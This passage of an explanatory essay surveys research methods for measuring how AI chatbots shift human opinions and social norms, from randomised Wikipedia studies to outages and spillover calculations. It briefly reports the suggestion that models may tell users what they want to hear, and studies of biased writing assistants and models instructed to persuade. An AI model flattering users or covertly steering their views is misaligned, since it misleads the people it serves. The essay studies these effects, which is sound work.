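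*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) includes an experiment in which 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right, with help from accurate, biased or noisy algorithms. The biased algorithm distorted people's own estimates about as much as the accurate one improved them, yet participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. The same people rated both algorithms, so a general reluctance to admit influence cannot explain the difference.

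People's memory of what they used to think is unreliable too. At the end of their experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before the task. Random assignment should have made the groups' answers similar on average, but the assistants shifted these recalled opinions by 0.14 standard deviations. If that figure, like the 0.19 and 0.22 for current opinions, is a comparison with the control group, subtracting recalled opinions from current ones would show only about a third of the change.

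Asking people whether AI has changed their views therefore measures perceived influence, which can be wrong in either direction. Ana, whose support for the charge did not change, might say yes because she found the chatbot helpful. Ben, who moved by 3 points, might say no because he now remembers having always supported the charge. A survey of the two would correctly count one person as influenced but identify the wrong one. Such answers may still be useful for studying trust in AI or finding people to interview.

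### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

People can keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop getting its help, much as players of the picture-guessing game kept using the chatbot's words. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples contained more dark cells or more light ones. Some saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which were right for most samples but always wrong for those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified these samples.

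| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In both experiments, people who had worked with the AI made its particular error far more often afterwards than people who had not. They also leaned towards that error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified for them. Practising alone first did not visibly protect people once they started working with the AI. Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not reliably stop people from following it either, since 81% of participants in the third experiment had noticed. The unaided phase was part of the same task, so Vicente and Matute did not test whether the habit lasts for weeks, although they write of long-term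 influence.

Glickman and Sharot found that a bias can grow as it passes from people to an AI and back. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. A new group of people then judged each set themselves before seeing the classifier's answer. Their own "more sad" judgements rose from 50% at baseline to 61% in the final block. The bias did not grow when the experiment used people in place of the classifier.

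This is a good measure of learning because participants judged each set before they saw the classifier's answer, so they could not simply copy it. They must have picked up the bias from earlier rounds.

These are classification and perception tasks with correct answers, and they provide little evidence about how far AI changes moral or political views. A resident deciding whether the car charge is fair can't settle the question by counting, and she may have commitments about it that nobody has about tissue samples. Glickman and Sharot came closer to measuring social attitudes when they showed people images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. Participants were then more likely to pick a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. This stereotype has social consequences, but it is a belief about who does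 a job, and someone could hold it while thinking that the profession should be more mixed.

### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the attitude change. Warnings were more effective in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), which used the tissue task again. Telling people the AI's error rate reduced the bias they acquired more than telling them its accuracy, even though "20% wrong" and "80% correct" give the same information. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but warned participants still made more errors than people who had worked without AI.

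The difference may be that a warned participant in the tissue task can check by looking at the cells, while someone writing about the death penalty has no such test. The writer may instead judge a biased suggestion by whether it seems reasonable, and most people thought it did. This explanation is a guess, and the warnings were also worded differently.

What people are told about a source also seems to affect how much it persuades them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT, which had been instructed to change their minds about an economic policy. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed, and this made it less persuasive. By contrast, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found no such reduction when people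 learned only that an AI had written a policy message. People may discount a message more readily when they think its source favours the other party than when they know only that an AI wrote it.

Because the warnings failed, researchers can't assume that people who know about AI bias are free of its influence, so they can't use a group of well-informed users in place of a control group.

### Deliberation as a standard for legitimate influence

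Not all influence is a problem. Ben may have raised his support for the charge because the chatbot correctly explained that most of the revenue would pay for buses. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge such changes without first agreeing which opinions are right. It compares them with changes in deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts with competing views and then answer the original questions again.

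Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as voting rules, energy, taxes and chatbot design. They randomly assigned 4,088 people to talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about either one set of proposals or travel. Unlike the writing assistants, these models had no instructions to favour a side.

About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers differed by an average of 0.94 points on a 10-point scale for the general political questions and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include ordinary inconsistency. Someone who answers 6 one day and 7 the next without changing her mind still adds a one-point difference. The comparison with the travel group is better evidence, and it shows that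 the models shifted opinion.

Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the deliberative polls. The association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), and there was no sign of it among people who had discussed travel. But deliberation had reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the gap was practically unchanged after the conversations with models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models may be more likely than fellow citizens with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

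If attitudes shift in the same direction as in the poll, that is some evidence that people are responding to reasons, but it cannot establish that the process was legitimate. A chatbot that invented favourable bus statistics might move residents the same way as an honest briefing and so do just as well on this comparison. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms could differ, and they advise against training models to match the polls. They also note that experts have to choose the briefing material, that all the data are American and that old polls go out of date. A mismatch does not prove manipulation either, because a model could have better information than the poll's participants had.

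The benchmark also does not change what counts as AI influence. Ben's 3 points are influence whether the chatbot informed him or misled him.

### Expectations and appropriateness ratings

An attitude survey does not measure a norm, because a norm depends on what people expect of one another. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough others follow a rule. A normative expectation is a belief that enough others think one ought to follow it, and may penalise those who don't. She counts a rule as a social norm in a group if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it provided they have both expectations.

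Parents who switch off their engines while they wait outside a school may be acting from habit, moral conviction or a norm. It is a habit if they do it to save fuel and would do it whatever anyone else did. It is a moral conviction if they would do it on principle even if everyone else left their engines running and thought nothing of it. It is a norm if they do it because the other parents do and would disapprove of anyone who didn't. The behavior looks the same in all three cases, so researchers have to ask parents what they expect other parents to do and to disapprove of, and what they would do themselves if those expectations changed.

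Parents asked directly whether idling is acceptable may give their own opinion or the answer that sounds best. In 2013 the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a method of paying people to report the shared view instead. Participants read a description of an action and rate how socially appropriate it is, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. They earn money if their rating matches the most common rating in the group. A parent who considers idling harmless but believes the others disapprove of it has the best chance of earning the money by rating it inappropriate.

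The method works if a shared norm is the most obvious thing for people to agree on. But they might coordinate on something else, such as the answer they think a respectable person would give. If most of them had read the same chatbot's opinion, they might coordinate on that, even if it didn't affect their behavior. The ratings also measure expected approval, not how many people are expected to comply, so a study of norms needs separate questions about behavior.

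In the experiments on AI influence described above, Jakesch, Williams-Ceci, Hewitt and their colleagues asked participants for their own opinions. They did not ask what participants thought others do or approve of, so none of the experiments measured a norm in this way. The results are evidence that AI can change attitudes, but they do not show whether it changes norms.

### A survey of one norm before and after AI exposure

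Suppose researchers give parents at randomly chosen schools a chatbot for planning the school run, and its answers happen to imply that everyone leaves their engine running while they wait. Parents at the other schools get no chatbot. The researchers survey both groups before introducing the chatbot and again three months later, and count the waiting cars with their engines off. The table shows two invented outcomes at the chatbot schools, assuming nothing changes at the others.

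| Measure | Before | Only opinions change | The norm changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should parents switch off while they wait?" (share saying yes) | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| "How many parents in ten here switch off?" (average answer) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| "How many in ten here think parents should?" (average answer) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Idling rated inappropriate, with payment for matching the most common rating | 85% | 83% | 35% |
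| Waiting cars with the engine off | 75% | 72% | 40% |

If only opinions change, many parents stop believing in the rule but still expect other parents to follow and approve of it, so most keep switching off. An ordinary attitude survey would show a large effect, which someone could easily misreport as the collapse of the norm. The norm might collapse later, once parents start telling each other what they think, so it is worth repeating the survey.

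When the norm changes, private opinion barely moves, so an attitude survey would find almost no change. Parents now idle their engines because they expect other parents to do it and think that others accept it. They are right that others idle, but they overestimate how many accept it, since 78% still think that parents should switch off. Comparing the first and third rows reveals this mistake, and telling parents the true figure might help to restore the rule.

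Expectations and compliance could both fall without one causing the other, so the survey also needs to ask what parents would do under different conditions. The researchers could ask each parent what she would do at a school where nine in ten parents switch off and nine in ten approve of it, then vary each number separately. If parents say they would switch off in every case, they were not following a norm in Bicchieri's sense, and the drop in compliance needs another explanation, such as a cold winter.

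The researchers randomise schools rather than individual parents because parents with the chatbot would influence those without it at the school gate, shrinking the difference between the two groups. An experiment on unconnected individuals, like most online studies, can show that a chatbot changes what people believe about a norm, but the norm itself changes only if enough people who deal with each other come to share the new expectations and act on them.

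This makes norms expensive to study, because the answers of parents at one school are correlated, like the residents' letters to the council. If the correlation were 0.1, a survey of 100 parents at each of 20 schools would give about as much information as 183 independent answers, too few to detect an effect as small as the one Jakesch and colleagues found on attitudes.

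## Separating AI influence from other causes of change

Suppose the town's yearly survey shows that the share of residents who call the car charge unfair to low-paid drivers has risen from 20% to 29% since 2022. Chatbots nearly always mention this argument when someone asks about the charge. They may have caused the rise, but at least four other explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

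| Rival explanation | How it could happen in the town | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Models learned the argument from people | It was already spreading in local papers and forums, which later became training data | See whether the rise began before residents had chatbots |
| People and models reacted to the same event | The council cancelled the early buses, and chatbots found the news through web search | Compare towns that kept their early buses |
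| People inclined to the view use AI more | Low-paid drivers happen to be keen chatbot users | Look up what users said in surveys before they started |
| People reached it independently | The first bills arrived, and more residents thought about who could afford them | Ask people who have not consulted a chatbot |

These checks can weaken an explanation but rarely eliminate it. An argument that was spreading before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 may have spread faster because of chatbots, so an early start does not rule out AI influence. A later start does not establish AI influence either, because many other things have changed since then.

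### Why resemblance and timing are not enough

Public opinion and a model's answers are hard to separate because each can shape the other. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, analysed a similar difficulty, known as the reflection problem, which arises when a researcher observes how people in a group behave and tries to infer whether the group's average behaviour influences its members. The name comes from a person and their mirror image, which move almost simultaneously, so their movements alone do not show which one causes the other.

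A simplified version shows why more data of the same type would not help. Suppose a resident's agreement with the fairness argument, *y*, depends on the average agreement in her street, *m*, and on the share of low-paid workers there, *x*:

y = a + bm + cx + individual differences.

Averaging over the street gives m = a + bm + cx, and therefore

m = (a + cx) / (1 − b).

If average agreement rises by 0.6 points for every extra point of *x*, the neighbours may have no influence on each other (b = 0, c = 0.6) or a great deal (b = 0.5, c = 0.3). Both pairs of values fit the street averages equally well. Individual answers don't show which pair is right either, because everyone in a street has the same *m* and *x*.

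The same problem arises if a chatbot's answers follow its users' opinions. Manski also shows that inference is impossible unless the researcher already knows who belongs to which group. For AI influence, the researcher would need to know who saw which answers, and outside researchers rarely do.

Tracing an argument from one resident to the next is no easier. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that three processes are generally impossible to separate without strong assumptions: people influencing their friends, people choosing friends who resemble them (homophily), and people's own traits affecting their behaviour. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two students who become friends because both are recovering from injuries, and who both gain weight for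 the same reason. An observer could easily conclude that one had influenced the other. Friends also tend to share surroundings, such as a bus route that the council has just cut.

Shalizi and Thomas show that asymmetries between friends can't identify a causal effect. Suppose Ana names Ben as a friend but he does not name her. Even if his earlier opinions predict hers better than hers predict his, that difference doesn't establish that he influenced her. They also show that simple imitation can produce a strong correlation between people's lasting traits and their choices, even when the two have no natural connection. If office workers talk mostly to each other and use chatbots more than other residents, an argument that spreads among them by word of mouth will correlate with chatbot use, even if it never appeared in a chatbot's output.

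### Posting Wikipedia articles at random

The strongest precedents for measuring influence on ideas are Wikipedia experiments in which researchers randomly chose which information to publish. For *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley had doctoral students write 43 articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They posted about half, nearly all in January 2015, and held back the rest as a control group.

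They then compared the articles with papers from 50 leading chemistry journals. Their measure of similarity ran from 0 to 100%, ignored word order and gave rare words more weight than common ones, so it could detect an article's influence on a paper that copied none of its sentences. Citations would have been a poor substitute, because only about 0.01% of scientific papers cite Wikipedia directly.

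| | Change in later papers' similarity to the articles |
|---|---|
| Articles held back | −0.08 percentage points |
| Articles posted | +0.04 percentage points |
| **Effect of posting** | **+0.12 percentage points** |

Scientific language was drifting away from both the posted and the held-back articles, so a comparison without the held-back ones would have missed about two thirds of the effect. Thompson and Hanley also studied existing Wikipedia articles and found a similar association of 0.14 points after adjusting for drift, but they could not interpret it causally because a scientific breakthrough can prompt both a Wikipedia article and further papers. Choosing at random which articles to post rules out this explanation.

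In Thompson and Hanley's simulations, the 0.12 points correspond to changing about 1 in 830 meaningful words. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.19 points, so an effect of some size is likely. Posting the Wikipedia articles made papers' introductions, results and conclusions more similar to them, but had no clear effect on methods sections. Scientists may not use Wikipedia to plan experiments, or the study may have ended too soon to detect an effect on methods, since it covered papers published three to nine months after posting. A second wave of 45 econometrics articles attracted less than a thirtieth as many views as the first and was too weak to test the effect.

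Because the measure is still based on words, it can't distinguish a chemist who adopted an idea from one who adopted the usual term for an idea she already had. It also can't identify which papers Wikipedia influenced, because the effect is visible only in the average.

### Testing whether Wikipedia affects judges

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to Irish courts and measured an outcome closer to argument. Law students and staff wrote articles on 154 Supreme Court decisions, matched in pairs by area of law, year and citation history. The researchers posted one randomly chosen article from each pair, most of them in May 2020, and counted how often judges cited each decision up to the end of that year.

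| Court citing the decision | Effect on monthly citations per decision | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All courts | +0.122 | 0.074 |
| High Court | +0.129 | Below 0.001 |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 0.885 |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 0.931 |

The rate rose by 23% overall, which is only marginally significant, and by 66% in the High Court, where the evidence is much stronger. Thompson and colleagues suggest that time pressure explains the difference between courts, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments and the appeal courts had one for every 26. This is plausible, but workload was not randomly assigned.

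Judgments also became more similar in wording to the posted articles than to those held back. The increase remained when the researchers removed quotations from the articles, which suggests that judgments reflected the students' own analysis as well as the decisions. This evidence is weaker than the citation result, with p-values between 0.035 and 0.137 depending on the analysis.

The researchers had no access to lawyers' court filings, so they could not tell whether judges, their staff or lawyers had read Wikipedia. They argue that judges or their staff probably did, because supportive citations increased and citations distinguishing a case did not. But supportive citations were already about seven times as common. The same percentage increase in the rarer type would have added only about 0.002 citations a month, so the contrast is weak evidence of who read the articles. The study is good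 evidence that an accessible summary changes which precedents judges cite, but it does not show that any case ended differently.

### What a similar experiment with AI answers would need

Everyone who opened one of the Wikipedia articles saw nearly the same text, and Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. But a chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, and only the provider can see all of them. An equivalent experiment with a chatbot would therefore almost certainly need the provider's cooperation and a log of what users saw.

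Researchers could choose 40 local questions and find two sound but rarely used arguments for each. They would randomly select one argument from each pair for the chatbot to mention whenever the question came up, and the chatbot would leave out the other. Coders who did not know which arguments had been selected would count both in letters, council minutes and surveys from before and after the chatbot began mentioning them. If the selected arguments became more common than their partners, the chatbot would be the likely cause, even if nobody repeated its wording.

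Such an experiment would also need a lot of traffic, as the econometrics articles show. It would need independent ethical review because it changes the advice people get on public questions, though pairing equally good arguments limits the harm. Researchers without a provider's help could publish web pages for chatbots to find, but residents might read the pages themselves, so the result would combine the chatbots' influence with the pages' direct influence.

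### Randomly encouraging people to use AI

Researchers can seldom make people use a chatbot or stop them, but they can offer a random group a free subscription, or pay a random group to give chatbots up. Suppose 70% of residents with a free subscription use a chatbot, compared with 40% of the others, and that 29% of the first group and 26% of the second accept the fairness argument. The estimated effect of using a chatbot is

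difference in outcome / difference in use = (29 − 26) / (70 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

This calculation compares everyone offered a subscription with everyone who was not, so it avoids the self-selection that affects a comparison of users with non-users. The estimate applies only to people whose use depended on the offer. The calculation also assumes that the offer affected opinions only by changing chatbot use, and that it did not discourage anyone from using a chatbot. The main drawback is the sample size required. When an offer changes the behaviour of 30% of people, the study needs about 11 times as many participants as one in which everyone complies (1 / 0.3²).

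Researchers can keep people in a trial for weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a 28-day trial in which researchers randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT. Studies of opinion could use the same method, but this trial is not evidence about opinions because it measured outcomes such as loneliness and dependence.

### Introducing a tool in some places first

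When a company releases an AI tool country by country, the countries still waiting for it give researchers a temporary comparison group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool on the petition site Change.org that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. In late 2023, writers in the United States, Britain and Canada had full access to it for eleven weeks before writers in Australia did. The researchers subtracted the change in Australian petitions from the change in the other countries' petitions, a method called difference-in-differences.

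Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%. The average similarity between two petitions rose by 0.056, or 23%, from a base of 0.240. Independent raters rated petitions from people with access as better written and more persuasive, but there was no sign that these petitions attracted more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3.

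The method assumes that petitions in all four countries would have changed similarly without the tool. Their trends were parallel before its introduction, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Corpus and colleagues found the same pattern when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison. A surge of new writers is an unlikely explanation, because the number of people writing petitions did not change detectably. People who wrote one petition before the tool and another after it also made the second one longer.

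The study provides strong evidence that the built-in AI tool changed petitions, but weaker evidence that it changed ideas. The similarity scores came from embeddings of whole petitions, so they reflect style as well as argument, and nobody asked the writers what they believed. Australians could also use ChatGPT elsewhere, so the study estimates the effect of adding a built-in tool rather than the effect of AI overall. Coding the arguments in the same petitions would be a natural next step.

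### Outages and bans

An unexpected outage makes a chatbot unavailable for reasons unrelated to its users' opinions. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages, all during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024, with trading in the same shares at the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During outages, trading volume among small private investors fell by 5.6%, and three measures of disagreement between investors rose. Share prices also moved together less. The strongest common pattern in price movements across the market explained 11.4% of their variation during outages and 17.0% at other times.

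One study of ChatGPT outages concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike. Of the outage and ban studies, it comes closest to studying opinions, but beliefs were inferred from trading, without records of any individual's trades or chatbot use. Fewer people also traded during the outages. Another study, described by Singapore Management University, found that trading volume fell by roughly 10%. Prices could have moved together less because ChatGPT users stopped trading, even if nobody's beliefs changed.

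Outages are also a poor way to measure lasting influence. A resident who learned the fairness argument from a chatbot in May will still know it during an outage in June. Comparing her opinion during the outage with her opinion on an ordinary day would show no effect, even though the chatbot had changed her mind.

Longer bans should help with this, but people find ways around them. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, output fell only briefly, which *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes to users getting past the block. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, points out that such users dilute the estimated effect. For example, if a ban would have changed an outcome by 5 points but 40% of users evaded it, the average change would be only 3 points. Other chatbots also remained legal, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative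 AI* (2024) notes, so the ban tested only the effect of losing one product. These three studies examined work and productivity, not opinions.

### Comparing models on the same question

Researchers can also randomly assign people to different chatbots and ask everyone about the same issue. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) did this in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models argued either against a higher minimum wage or for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition, and participants reported their attitudes immediately afterwards. Because the researchers told the models which side to take, differences in the models' effects would reflect persuasive skill, not any slant they have in ordinary use.

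The deliberation experiment by Hewitt and colleagues is closer to ordinary use. Its control group talked to a chatbot about travel. This mattered because half of the twelve topics were about chatbots, and simply using one might change someone's opinion of them.

A comparison between models cannot detect influence they share. If one chatbot raises acceptance of the fairness argument by 10 points and another by 9, their users differ by only 1 point. Measuring the shared 9 points requires a control group that uses neither chatbot.

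### How spillover hides AI influence

Suppose 40% of the town's residents use chatbots. In the survey, 32% of users and 27% of non-users accept the fairness argument, which gives the 29% for the whole town. Assume that without AI, acceptance would have risen from 20% to 22% in both groups, perhaps because of the bus cuts.

| | Users | Non-users | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 20% | 20% |
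| Now, if there had been no AI | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Now, with AI | 32% | 27% | 29% |
| **AI influence** | **10 points** | **5 points** | **7 points** |

Comparing users with non-users gives 5 points, half the true effect on users, because the argument has also reached non-users through neighbours and the local paper. The error is worse for the town as a whole. A researcher who credits AI with 5 points for each user and nothing for anyone else will attribute 2 points (40% of 5) to AI, when the true figure is 7. Comparing the town's results with the earlier survey gives 9 points, which is too high because it includes the 2-point rise that would have happened anyway.

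The problem tends to grow as more people use AI. If the figure later reaches 35% among users and 33% among non-users, but would still be 22% without AI, the gap between the groups will have shrunk to 2 points while the effect on users will have grown to 13 points. Someone who tracked only the gap would wrongly conclude that AI influence was disappearing.

Randomising individuals does not remove spillover from users to non-users. With spillover, the groups in the free-subscription trial would score 30.5% and 29%, and the formula would give 1.5 / 0.3, or 5 points, instead of 10. A trial can solve this by randomising whole towns, leaving some without the chatbot and offering it to only some residents in the others. Comparing non-users in the two types of town measures spillover directly, and comparing users with residents of the towns without the chatbot gives the full 10 points.

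A comparison with control towns requires many towns, and it works only if arguments do not spread between them. If a national newspaper printed the fairness argument, it would reach the control towns too. Similarly, ChatGPT may have affected the comparison words in the podcast study by Yakura and colleagues.

### When the human reference text contains AI ideas

When researchers compare AI text with a human reference made of recent writing, filtering that writing with a text detector leaves arguments from chatbots in it, as it did at Newspaper B.

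Let *h* be the share of letters that would make the fairness argument without AI, *a* the share of chatbot-written letters that make it, and *c* the share of supposedly human letters whose arguments came from a chatbot. If those letters use the argument as often as the chatbot's own do, then

measured difference = (1 − c)(a − h).

With a = 60% and h = 20%, the true difference is 40 points. If a quarter of the reference letters contain chatbot arguments, the measured difference falls to 30 points, and if half do, it falls to 20. A researcher who repeated the comparison every year might wrongly conclude that the difference was shrinking because chatbots were becoming more like people, rather than because people were adopting chatbot arguments.

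Updating the baseline each year hides gradual change. If acceptance of an argument rises from 20% to 23%, 26% and then 29% over three years, each yearly comparison shows a rise of only 3 percentage points, although the total rise is 9.

### Archives, pre-registration and panels

The obvious remedy is an archive of reliably dated text from before late 2022. Researchers need copies saved at the time, because someone may have edited a web page since the date printed on it. An archive like this keeps the baseline free of chatbot arguments, but it also becomes outdated. In the town's case, it can establish the 20%, but not the 22% that opinion would have reached without AI. It also can't help with questions that nobody discussed before 2022.

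Pre-registration means publishing the markers and the planned analysis before looking at the results. It stops researchers from searching hundreds of arguments and reporting the few that happened to rise. If they tested 100 arguments, none of which had changed, about five would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Corpus and colleagues pre-registered their main analysis of petition style and outcomes but added the similarity analysis later, so the 23% increase deserves somewhat more caution than the increase in length. Pre-registration can't correct a bad comparison group, and a marker chosen in advance may miss an argument that nobody expected.

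In repeated panels, researchers ask the same people over several years about their opinions, their reasons and their use of AI. This keeps a change in who answers from being mistaken for a change in opinion, and can show whether someone accepted the fairness argument before she first used a chatbot. It can't show why she changed her mind, because she may have started using a chatbot after the bus cuts made her interested in the charge. A panel that starts now may also include people AI has already influenced, and asking them what they used to think will not recover the missing baseline.

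The longer researchers wait, the harder it becomes to recover a baseline without AI influence. Once nearly everyone uses chatbots or hears from people who do, researchers can still randomise which chatbot people use, or how much they use it, and measure the effect of those differences. But they will have no comparison group whose views formed without AI.
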